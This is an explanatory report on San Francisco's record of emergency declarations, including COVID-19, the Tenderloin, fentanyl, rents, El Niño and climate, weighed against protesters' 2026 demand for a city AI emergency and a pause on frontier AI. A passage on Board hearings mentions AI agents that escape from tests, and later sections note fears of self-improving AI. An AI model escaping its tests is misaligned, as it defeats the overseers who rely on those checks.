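| COVID-19 | February 25, 2020 | Local emergency | Concurred on March 3 | Staffing, contracts, evictions, delivery fees | Fewer than 500 deaths in the first year |
| Tenderloin | December 17, 2021 | Local emergency | 8 to 2 | Contracting, hiring and planning rules | A new centre, but no fall in overdose deaths |
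| Fentanyl | February 2025 | Ordinance | 10 to 1 | Bidding, Board approval, limits on seeking donations | Overdose deaths down about 2 percent in 2025 |
| Rents | September 10, 2026 | Announcement with a package of bills | None on the emergency itself | None until the bills passed | New tenant laws within ten weeks |
| El Niño | October 23, 2026 | Local emergency | Not in the news reports | Contracting and budget transfers | Too early to tell |

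### Emergencies declared before the harm arrived

The protesters would probably most like to claim the coronavirus proclamation as a precedent. When Mayor Breed issued it, no San Francisco resident had a confirmed case. That was still true when the Board concurred a week later. The city announced its first two cases on March 5.

At first the proclamation changed little that residents would have noticed. It let departments reassign staff, plan and buy faster, and track costs that the state or federal government might later repay. The health officer, Tomás Aragón, ordered residents to stay at home on March 16, acting with neighbouring counties and using powers over disease that state law gives to health officers. That order is the part of the pandemic response that looks most like a pause, but it did not depend on the mayor's proclamation, and the power behind it does not extend to AI.

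Breed did give some orders of her own to private businesses. She stopped landlords from evicting tenants who had lost income because of the pandemic, and in April 2020 she barred delivery apps from charging restaurants commissions above 15 percent. DoorDash and Uber are headquartered in San Francisco, so the cap is a case of a mayor using emergency powers to bind local technology companies. DoorDash and Grubhub sued only after the Board made the cap permanent in 2021, and the city loosened it the following year.

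The delivery cap is a better precedent for the marchers than the stay-at-home order, but it had two advantages that a pause on frontier AI would lack. The apps sold a service to restaurants in San Francisco, so they couldn't avoid the cap by moving their engineers to Oakland. And no state law barred cities from regulating delivery commissions.

The supervisors can do little when the mayor disagrees with them. In April 2020 they unanimously passed an emergency ordinance that required the city to secure 8,250 hotel rooms by April 26, mostly for homeless people. Breed let it become law without her signature and did not carry it out. The city rented fewer than 3,000 rooms. If the supervisors passed an AI emergency ordinance over Lurie's objections, he could easily decline to carry it out too.

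Emergency measures also tend to last. Breed's proclamation stayed in force until June 30, 2023, more than three years after she issued it, and other laws came to depend on its end date. The city's annotated rent ordinance (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) lists an amendment that gave tenants protections for rent that came due up to 60 days after the proclamation ended. Other laws could also come to depend on an open-ended AI emergency, and each would give somebody a reason to oppose ending it.

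Fewer than 500 San Franciscans died of COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic, a death rate roughly a third of the national one. The early proclamation contributed only a little to this. The stay-at-home order and the large number of residents who could work from home surely mattered more. The proclamation gave the city a few more weeks to prepare, a modest but real benefit when cases are doubling every few days.

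Lurie's El Niño declaration followed the same logic. On October 23, 2026, five weeks after the march, he proclaimed a local emergency over storms that had not yet arrived. El Niño is a warming of the Pacific that often brings heavy rain to California. According to KQED's *San Francisco Declares Local Emergency in Preparation for Historic El Niño*, federal forecasters put the chance of a record-breaking one by the end of the year at 83 percent. A report from the University of California, Davis, had just named some of the places most likely to flood, including the runways at San Francisco's airport.

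Mayor Lurie's El Niño declaration let departments skip some contracting rules to buy flood barriers, pumps, generators, first-aid supplies, shelter materials and portable toilets, according to *SF Mayor Declares Local Emergency to Allow For Increased El Niño Preparedness* (Maxwell, 2026). The relaxed rules covered at least six departments, including the port, the airport, the transit agency and the public utilities. Lurie could also move money within and between departments, which is quicker than asking the Board for a supplemental appropriation but only shifts money the city has already budgeted.

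The Board had until October 30 to ratify the emergency, with one regular Tuesday meeting before then. News reports of the declaration appeared the same day, before any vote, and the later public announcements do not mention a vote. A refusal would have been big news, and odd, because other governments were also declaring emergencies over El Niño. Governor Newsom proclaimed a state of emergency in September. San Diego's council voted for a local emergency on October 6, as KPBS's *City council confirms local emergency ahead of expected heavy El Niño season* (2026) reported, and Sonoma County's supervisors had issued one too.

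It is too soon to say whether the preparations worked, because most of this winter is still to come. A fair test would compare this winter's damage with that of an earlier bad winter. Before Thanksgiving, the San Francisco Department of Emergency Management warned businesses that recent rain had raised the risk of street flooding. On November 23, Lurie expanded the city's shelter capacity for the storm season.

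In January 2023, Breed proclaimed an emergency after storms had begun. She made it retroactive to New Year's Eve so that the city could recover its costs, according to the San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *City Issues Retroactive Local Proclamation of Emergency*. KALW's *Breed declares state of emergency in SF, amid punishing storms* (2023) put the federal share of those costs at 75 percent.

The supervisors treat this kind of reimbursement as routine. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Designation of Agents Authorized to Obtain Disaster and Emergency Assistance Funding*, approved ten to none in May 2026, names the officials who may apply for state and federal disaster money after a mayor's proclamation. The hope of reimbursement gives a city with flooded streets a strong reason to proclaim an emergency.

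### Emergencies over problems that were already old

Breed proclaimed an emergency in the Tenderloin, a poor neighbourhood next to City Hall, on December 17, 2021, when drug overdoses were killing hundreds of San Franciscans a year. The emergency would expire after seven days unless the supervisors ratified it, so they had to meet on December 23. The hearing lasted ten hours, and they approved the emergency by eight votes to two early on December 24.

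The majority that approved the Tenderloin declaration was unhappy. 48 Hills' *Supes approve mayor's emergency declaration for Tenderloin*, which is openly hostile to the mayor, reported that Breed did not attend and that her staff had only a draft plan, which they had not shown the supervisors in advance. Breed had said publicly that drug users who refused services would face arrest, but her emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the supervisors that staff were not building the plan that way. A deputy city attorney confirmed that the declaration would let Breed spend more on the police without asking the Board. Supervisors Dean Preston and Shamann Walton voted no.

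Carroll argued that the emergency was needed because ordinary rules made it too hard to fill jobs and sign contracts. The objection in 48 Hills was that the mayor could have fixed those rules long before. Both points seem right. If a city's normal procedures are too slow for a crisis that has lasted for years, declaring an emergency will help for a while, but the procedures will be just as slow when it ends.

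By January 18, 2022, the city had opened a centre on Market Street, first called the Tenderloin Linkage Center, where people could get food, showers and referrals to treatment or housing. The emergency helped the city get past contracting and planning rules that might have delayed the centre for months. Breed let the emergency expire in March, after 90 days, but the centre stayed open until December. It cost about $22 million, and its staff reversed more than 300 overdoses, some of which would surely have been fatal elsewhere.

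About 640 people died of overdoses in San Francisco in 2021, about 650 in 2022 and 810 in 2023. Deaths did not fall in 2022, though the centre was open for almost the whole year. The jump in 2023, after the centre closed, could mean that it had been saving lives and that closing it was a mistake. But changes in the drug supply and in policing could explain either pattern, so the citywide totals can't show how much good the centre did.

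Lurie promised during his 2024 campaign to declare a fentanyl state of emergency on his first day as mayor. Instead, he introduced an ordinance in his first week, and the Board passed it as an ordinary law, with only Walton voting against it. An ordinance avoided the deadlines that come with a proclamation. It was probably also the safer choice, because fentanyl had been in the city for years and a court that expects an emergency to be unforeseen might not have accepted it as one.

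The Fentanyl State of Emergency Ordinance waived or loosened three sets of rules for work on drugs, homelessness, mental health and public-safety hiring:

- Departments could award contracts, leases and grants without competitive bidding.
- Contracts of up to $25 million could go ahead unless the Board acted within 45 days. Lurie had originally asked for $50 million.
- Officials could, for a limited time, ask for donations from people and companies with business before the city, which its ethics rules normally forbid.

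The last of these declarations had the clearest effect. In spring 2025, Lurie announced $37.5 million in private money for his programme on homelessness and addiction.

Overdose deaths fell from about 635 in 2024 to about 620 in 2025. In a January 2026 announcement listed in *News from the Office of the Mayor*, the mayor's office called the 2025 total the lowest since the fentanyl crisis began. That is true, but most of the recent decline came before Lurie took office. Deaths dropped by more than a fifth in 2024 and by about 2 percent during the ordinance's first year.

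### The rent emergency had no legal force

Most coverage of Lurie's rent emergency, a week before the march, used the word "declared" without explaining what kind of declaration it was. The San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions* describes six proposed ordinances and more than $30 million in spending, but cites no proclamation, emergency clause or order. The only local emergency in the office's list of announcements that autumn is the one over El Niño.

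The rent emergency was an announcement rather than a real proclamation, so it neither lapsed nor triggered the state's 10 percent cap on rent increases. A proclamation would have lapsed at the end of September 17, the day of the march, unless the Board had ratified it by then. It might also have triggered the cap. The California Apartment Association's *Only Del Norte and Siskiyou counties remain under emergency price gouging restrictions* warned landlords that local declarations can do so.

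The city said the median rent rose 25.6 percent in a year, to nearly $4,500 a month according to *Too Damn High* (Brinklow, 2026). Eviction notices rose 44 percent over the city's latest yearlong reporting period, according to *SF Mayor Declares Rent Emergency, Announces Several Tenant Protection Proposals* (Maxwell, 2026). Lurie's office counted just over 1,000 notices so far in 2026. The Eviction Defense Collaborative, a legal-aid group, said landlords had started more than 2,400 evictions since January, so the two must be counting different things.

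Mission Local blamed the AI boom for the rise in rents. Lurie referred to a boom without mentioning AI, and his office pointed to years of weak housing construction. Even so, this was the closest San Francisco came that month to an official emergency about the effects of AI, and it concerned the rents AI companies' employees can afford rather than the technology those companies build.

Most of the money, $27 million, was for about 650 very poor households that were going to lose federal rent vouchers at the end of the year. Another $3 million would give 400 households a lawyer for their whole eviction case instead of part of it. Supervisor Jackie Fielder's bill would stop landlords from evicting tenants over debts smaller than one month of the federal government's "fair market rent". Supervisor Danny Sauter's bill would limit yearly rent increases for rent-controlled tenants to 10 percent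 when a landlord adds the cost of building work or uses increases saved up from earlier years.

None of this needed emergency powers. Lurie signed one set of tenant protections on October 29, seven weeks after the announcement, and another on November 19. Seven weeks is quick for housing law, though it would be slow in a flood. Judging by their titles, the two sets covered evictions, legal help and sudden rent increases, which were the core of the package. Sauter's cap was written to apply from the day he introduced it, so landlords could not rush through increases while the Board debated.

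The word "emergency" may also have helped win over Fielder and Supervisor Chyanne Chen. Both endorsed the package, though they rarely agree with Lurie on housing and had voted against his main housing plan the year before, as Brinklow noted. But Fielder had announced her bill a week earlier, so the mayor was partly joining an effort already under way. Tenant advocate Meg Heisler of the Anti-Displacement Coalition told Mission Local that the package was incomplete because landlords also press tenants to accept a lump sum and leave.

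The mayor declared an emergency that had no legal force, attached it to a package of his own and the supervisors' bills, and had new laws to sign within ten weeks. Of all the cases here, this one should interest supporters of the AI demand most, though it is not yet known whether rents or evictions have slowed as a result.

### Did declaring a climate emergency change anything?

The Board has also declared an emergency over climate change, a global danger that San Francisco cannot end by itself. Rafael Mandelman, now the Board's president, sponsored the resolution, which the Board adopted on April 2, 2019. Stop AI hoped to win him over in 2026.

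The resolution gave nobody new powers, but it called for the city's environment department to write a technical report on cutting emissions faster, which the department published that summer. In 2021 the city wrote a target of net-zero emissions by 2040 into its Environment Code and adopted a new climate plan. The San Francisco Environment Department's *Mayor Lurie Releases Five Year Update to Climate Action Plan* shows that planning was still under way in April 2026.

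It is hard to know how much of this the resolution caused. San Francisco was already cutting its emissions, which by 2019 were about 41 percent below their 1990 level. The resolution's most likely effect was on timing. It gave a department a deadline, and the department's report then gave supervisors a basis for legislation.

One of those laws, a 2020 ordinance sponsored by Mandelman, banned natural gas in most new buildings and raised a problem similar to the one an AI pause would face. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down a similar, earlier ban in Berkeley because federal energy law preempted it. Neither city's climate emergency declaration had given it more authority over gas pipes.

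More than 2,000 governments have declared climate emergencies since the Australian council of Darebin did so in 2016. In *Retrofitting an emergency approach to the climate crisis*, Nissen and Cretney (2022) studied two early declarations by councils in New Zealand. The councils took no exceptional powers and mostly applied the language of emergency to their usual procedures and existing climate work. Two councils is a very small sample, but San Francisco's experience looks similar.

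About three-quarters of British councils have declared a climate emergency. *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* (Howarth, Lane and Fankhauser, 2021) described a gap between what councils had declared and what they were doing. The campaign group Climate Emergency UK has since tried to measure that gap by scoring every council in the country. Its 2022 review found that about a fifth had no climate plan. In 2023 it scored what councils had done, using around 90 questions on areas such as buildings, transport and planning. The average score was 32 percent, and only 41 councils scored above 50 percent.

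Those scores reflect the group's own view of what a good council does, and some of the items cost money that councils don't have. A better scoring method still wouldn't show whether a declaration made a council do more, because the councils that declare an emergency are probably the ones that already cared about the climate. Still, the research as a whole fits the view that declarations often lead to plans but much less often to the actions in them.

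### How an AI emergency would compare

When declarations did some good, the city could reduce the harm with its own staff, buildings and money, or with rules for people doing business inside its borders. Somebody also had a list of things to do, and at least six supervisors were willing to vote for it. The legal form seems to have mattered less than any of these, since the rent package got results without an emergency and the Tenderloin emergency got only some of the results its supporters wanted.

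The demand for a pause is weak on the first point. San Francisco could buy pumps for a flood and hire nurses for an epidemic, but it has no equipment that makes a frontier model safer. It would have to rely entirely on an order to the companies, and state law almost certainly forbids such an order. A judge could quickly block it, and none of the city's earlier emergencies depended so heavily on a single order.

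The marchers named one measure and left its terms open. The El Niño declaration, by contrast, was specific enough that a purchasing officer could have started work the same day. A proclamation about AI-enabled attacks on city systems could be just as concrete. It might fund a backup phone system for the emergency call centre, or paper procedures that let hospitals and buses keep running when their networks are down.

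The Tenderloin vote is the most encouraging precedent on the third. At Christmas, eight supervisors approved an emergency they had barely been briefed on, for a mayor several of them were angry with. But nobody in the room doubted that people were dying a few streets away, and in February 2020 supervisors had at least seen the virus fill hospitals in Wuhan and northern Italy. Supervisors considering an AI emergency would first have to agree that there was one.

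The comparison has weaknesses, some of which help the protesters' case. Six cases under two mayors is not much to generalise from, and nobody knows what would have happened without the declarations. Judging an emergency by its measured results also works best for dangers that recur. Forecasters can put the chance of a record El Niño at 83 percent because they have decades of Pacific temperature data. There can be no such record for human extinction, so a city that required a forecast that good would never act on an unprecedented danger, however large.

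The pandemic is of limited use as a comparison because preventing infections in San Francisco helped people there even while the virus spread everywhere else. An AI pause that only San Francisco observed would do much less for its residents.

San Francisco produces a minute share of the world's greenhouse gases, so its 2019 climate emergency resolution could never have done much about global warming directly. But the city is home to two of the handful of companies at the front of AI development. If it had the legal power to restrain them, its decision would matter far more to the rest of the world than anything it has done about gas boilers.

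## How did the mayor and the supervisors respond?

San Francisco had not declared an emergency over AI by early December 2026. There is no known public reply to the marchers from Mayor Lurie, Board President Mandelman or any of the other ten supervisors.

The first of those statements is much more certain than the second. A proclamation would have forced the Board to vote within a week, and an AI emergency in the home city of OpenAI and Anthropic would have made national news. A binding ordinance would have drawn almost as much attention. But a supervisor could have talked to protesters on the steps of City Hall, or mentioned them in a committee meeting, without any reporter writing about it.

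### The record since September 17

The San Francisco Office of the Mayor put out 34 announcements between the march and November 23, including ones about a basketball victory parade and the return of a Uniqlo shop. None of the headlines mentions AI. This probably wasn't a snub to the protesters, because the office hadn't put AI in a headline since at least late November 2025, even in the week in April scheduled for a large AI conference that Mayor Lurie had personally welcomed to the city.

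Lurie may have had any of several ordinary reasons for not answering. The morning crowd was small, and the organisers don't seem to have given him a text to sign or reject. He was also promoting his rent package and had three Charter amendments on the November ballot. A city lawyer may have told him that state law rules out the order the marchers wanted. He might even share their fears but think Washington should deal with them. Nothing he is known to have said about the demand shows which explanation is right.

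No hearing or resolution on the demand appears in news coverage of the Board of Supervisors that autumn. The supervisors had proposed the moratorium on new data centres before the march and for local reasons, so it was not a reply to the protesters.

Scott Wiener, a former supervisor who represents San Francisco in the state Senate, was probably the city politician closest to the marchers' view. But in the September 4 appeal published in Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), he wanted the companies to agree on a slowdown among themselves and did not ask his former colleagues at City Hall to impose one.

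### Why speaking to the Board rarely gets an answer

Stop AI had started demonstrating at City Hall by the summer, according to Kaufmyn. News reports describe the demonstrations and a press conference but do not mention any testimony, so it is unclear whether the group's members have spoken at a supervisors' meeting.

If the people making the demand spoke at a Board meeting, the supervisors probably didn't answer them. Anyone can address the Board during general public comment, usually for two minutes, but California's open-meeting law, the Brown Act, generally stops the supervisors from discussing or acting on a subject that isn't on the published agenda. They may respond briefly or ask staff to look into it, but in practice they tend to listen and call the next speaker.

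The San Francisco Board of Supervisors met on July 14, 2026, three days after hundreds of people marched to stop the AI race. The draft minutes (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2026) list nine speakers in general public comment, with one line for each and no replies from supervisors. The subjects included alcoholics, a lack of support for first responders and vacancies on a city task force. None of the nine entries mentions AI, although one speaker was inaudible.

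Three of the speakers that day supported a resolution urging the federal government to keep the National Archives' San Francisco branch open. Supervisor Connie Chan had already sponsored it, and Mandelman and Supervisor Chyanne Chen added their names. The Board, which has no power over the National Archives or Congress, adopted the resolution 11 to 0 the same afternoon without sending it to a committee.

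Stop the AI Race could try the same approach. A resolution urging Congress or the Governor to slow frontier AI development would not need evidence of an emergency in San Francisco, and SB 53 would not block it, because the resolution would not regulate anyone. But a supervisor would have to introduce it, and no supervisor is known to have offered.

A committee hearing would give the protesters more time. In its agenda for July 21, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2026) urged the public to testify in committee, because the full Board does not take comment on matters that a committee has already heard. At a hearing, supervisors can question witnesses and debate their answers. A supervisor could also ask Lurie for his opinion at his monthly appearance before the Board.

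Stop AI has little time left to persuade Mandelman, the supervisor Kaufmyn most hoped to win over, because term limits require Mandelman to leave the Board in January 2027. He was willing to declare an emergency over a global danger in 2019, when he sponsored the climate emergency resolution, but no one has reported him publicly applying that reasoning to AI.

### Lurie's record with AI companies

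Lurie had ties to the industry before he took office. After he won the 2024 election, OpenAI's Sam Altman co-chaired his transition team.

In 2025, Lurie announced that HumanX, a conference for AI executives and researchers, would move from Las Vegas to the Moscone Center for April 7 to 9, 2026. The organisers expected more than 3,000 people. "AI is truly driving the future," Lurie said in his office's announcement, *Mayor Lurie Announces HumanX AI Conference Coming To San Francisco*. In the same announcement, his office celebrated OpenAI's expansion in Mission Bay, which would bring thousands of new employees and take the company past a million square feet of office space in the city. The data and AI company Databricks had promised to invest $1 billion in San Francisco the week before.

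At Brainstorm AI, a conference run by Fortune magazine, Lurie explained why he welcomes businesses so warmly. He thought the city government had treated employers badly before he arrived, though he also promised not to "move fast and break things" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We took our business community for granted,’ San Francisco’s new mayor admits*).

To order a stop to frontier development, Lurie would have to restrict work in offices he had been pleased to see fill up. He has political and economic reasons to refuse. San Francisco's downtown emptied during the pandemic, and AI companies have taken a lot of the vacant space. He has also seen the costs of their growth, since he called rents an emergency a week before the march.

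A mayor friendly with AI companies could still support a slowdown, since by Trazzi's account Amodei and Altman had both asked for government intervention. A mayor who wanted to please both men could support federal limits on frontier AI but reject a local order that applied to their San Francisco offices and not to all of their competitors.

### The Board's record on AI

The supervisors have made rules for the city's own use of AI, but have mostly used questions and resolutions to influence everyone else.

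In December 2024, the Board approved an ordinance by Supervisor Hillary Ronen that requires city departments to disclose the AI they use. According to Gazetteer SF's *No one really knows how San Francisco's government is using AI*, Ronen proposed it after learning that even the city's technology department did not know what AI other departments had. The city's chief information officer must publish an inventory that lists each tool's purpose, accuracy, biases and limits. Known uses at the time included spotting cyberattacks and confirming stroke diagnoses from medical scans.

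Ronen said the ordinance had a "surprisingly easy" passage, which is understandable because it placed very little burden on AI companies and the Board clearly had authority over city departments. Saira Hussain, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the ordinance but wanted the city to also require real analysis of the tools, since the inventory relies on departments' own reports. If the supervisors ever considered an emergency over attacks on city systems, the inventory would be a useful place to start looking for weak points.

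The Board has also backed state regulation. Before Dean Preston left the Board in January 2025, it unanimously passed his resolution supporting four state bills on AI in elections, according to his office's *With Rising AI-Generated Disinformation Circulating Nationally, Supervisor Preston Leads Local Response*. Preston had held a hearing on the subject the week before. While backing the state bills, he was also working with the City Attorney to strengthen local law against election disinformation.

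Hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025, and supervisors questioned the company about it in early March 2026, according to the nonprofit news site Local News Matters. State agencies license driverless taxis, so the Board could not order Waymo off the road on its own, but it could make the company explain itself in public. The supervisors could invite OpenAI and Anthropic to a similar hearing about agents that escape from tests, without first settling whether the city can regulate either company.

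Most recently, on September 1, 2026, just over two weeks before the march, the Board adopted a resolution urging Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider, to limit its use of AI in mental health services. Local News Matters reported that Kaiser's proposed contracts would have allowed it to replace therapists with AI, lay off clinicians and leave them out of decisions about how to provide care. The supervisors wanted Kaiser to revise those contracts but had no power to require it.

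The Kaiser resolution shows that the Board will tell a private company what to do with AI. But that resolution supported union members in a contract dispute, which made it easy to understand and politically familiar. The marchers' demand was much harder to vote for, even for a supervisor who distrusts technology companies, because it meant accepting a prediction about what future models might do and then stopping the main work of two important local employers.

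### What the protesters asked for next

After September, the protests in San Francisco continued, but the reported demands went to other people.

| Date in 2026 | Organiser | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 17 | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen in the morning | A city emergency and a pause on frontier development in San Francisco |
| October 20 | Irreplaceable | About two dozen | A national freeze and rules from Congress |
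| November 14 | Stop the AI Race | More than 100 | A treaty between the United States and China |
| November 19 | Stop AI and Ban RSI | About 150, including many journalists | A halt to Anthropic's share sale, and a ban on AI that improves itself |

The October protest was part of a walkout in 50 US cities and on college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) described its organiser, Irreplaceable, as a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August. Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, spoke at the San Francisco rally. The rally was on a Tuesday, when the Board normally meets, but the protesters gathered at OpenAI.

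Irreplaceable wants federal legislation, which makes sense because a federal law would apply to every developer in the country. With protesters in 50 cities, it could have asked 50 mayors for emergency declarations instead. Its union support might help if it ever took a proposal to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, given how the supervisors responded to Kaiser's therapists.

Stop the AI Race focused even less on City Hall in November. Middlebrook (2026) reported in *Protest calls for AI treaty* that its marchers wanted President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, to agree on a treaty at an upcoming summit in China. They carried a papier-mâché model of a handshake, with the US flag painted on one hand and the Chinese flag on the other. Trazzi helped lead the chants, and the group organised similar marches elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Members of Stop AI also took part.

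A treaty fits the group's older call for a conditional pause better than the September demand did, because an agreement between the two leading AI powers is the most obvious way for governments to arrange such a pause. Thomas White, a volunteer, told Middlebrook the aim was to end the "arms race dynamics" behind AI development.

One speaker that day, Mark Schlosberg of the environmental group Food and Water Watch, called for a stop to data centre construction, an issue over which the city does have power. The supervisors extended the city's data centre moratorium three days later. The timing is probably a coincidence, but such limits are the only part of the protesters' wider programme that the Board has adopted.

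The November 19 rally was held outside Anthropic's headquarters a few hours after the company's shares began trading. According to Gazetteer SF's *Faced with global extinction, anti-AI protestors ask Anthropic to ‘please stop’* (2026), Stop AI had called the day before for "immediate government action" to halt the share sale and shut down Anthropic's work towards superintelligence. In the part of its appeal that was reported, Stop AI did not specify which government should act. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees share sales, and San Francisco has no power to stop one.

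A separate group, Ban RSI, had planned a rally at the same place. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps making itself more capable without human input. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had helped cause the alarm in September, told the crowd that nobody inside the industry wants superintelligent AI, although some think it is inevitable. He was optimistic about the future if companies agree to slow down and accept strict regulation.

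That rally was on a Thursday morning, like the gathering in September. About a third of the crowd were journalists, and the other roughly 100 people were around four times September's morning turnout, so the working day can't fully explain why so few people came to ask the city to declare an emergency. Anthropic's record-breaking share sale gave people a much stronger reason to attend the rally, and two groups had advertised it.

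Stop the AI Race has not said it has dropped the September demand, so the group could return to City Hall. No other city or county is widely known to have declared an AI emergency or received a similar demand, though a small council could have passed a resolution that few people outside the town heard about.
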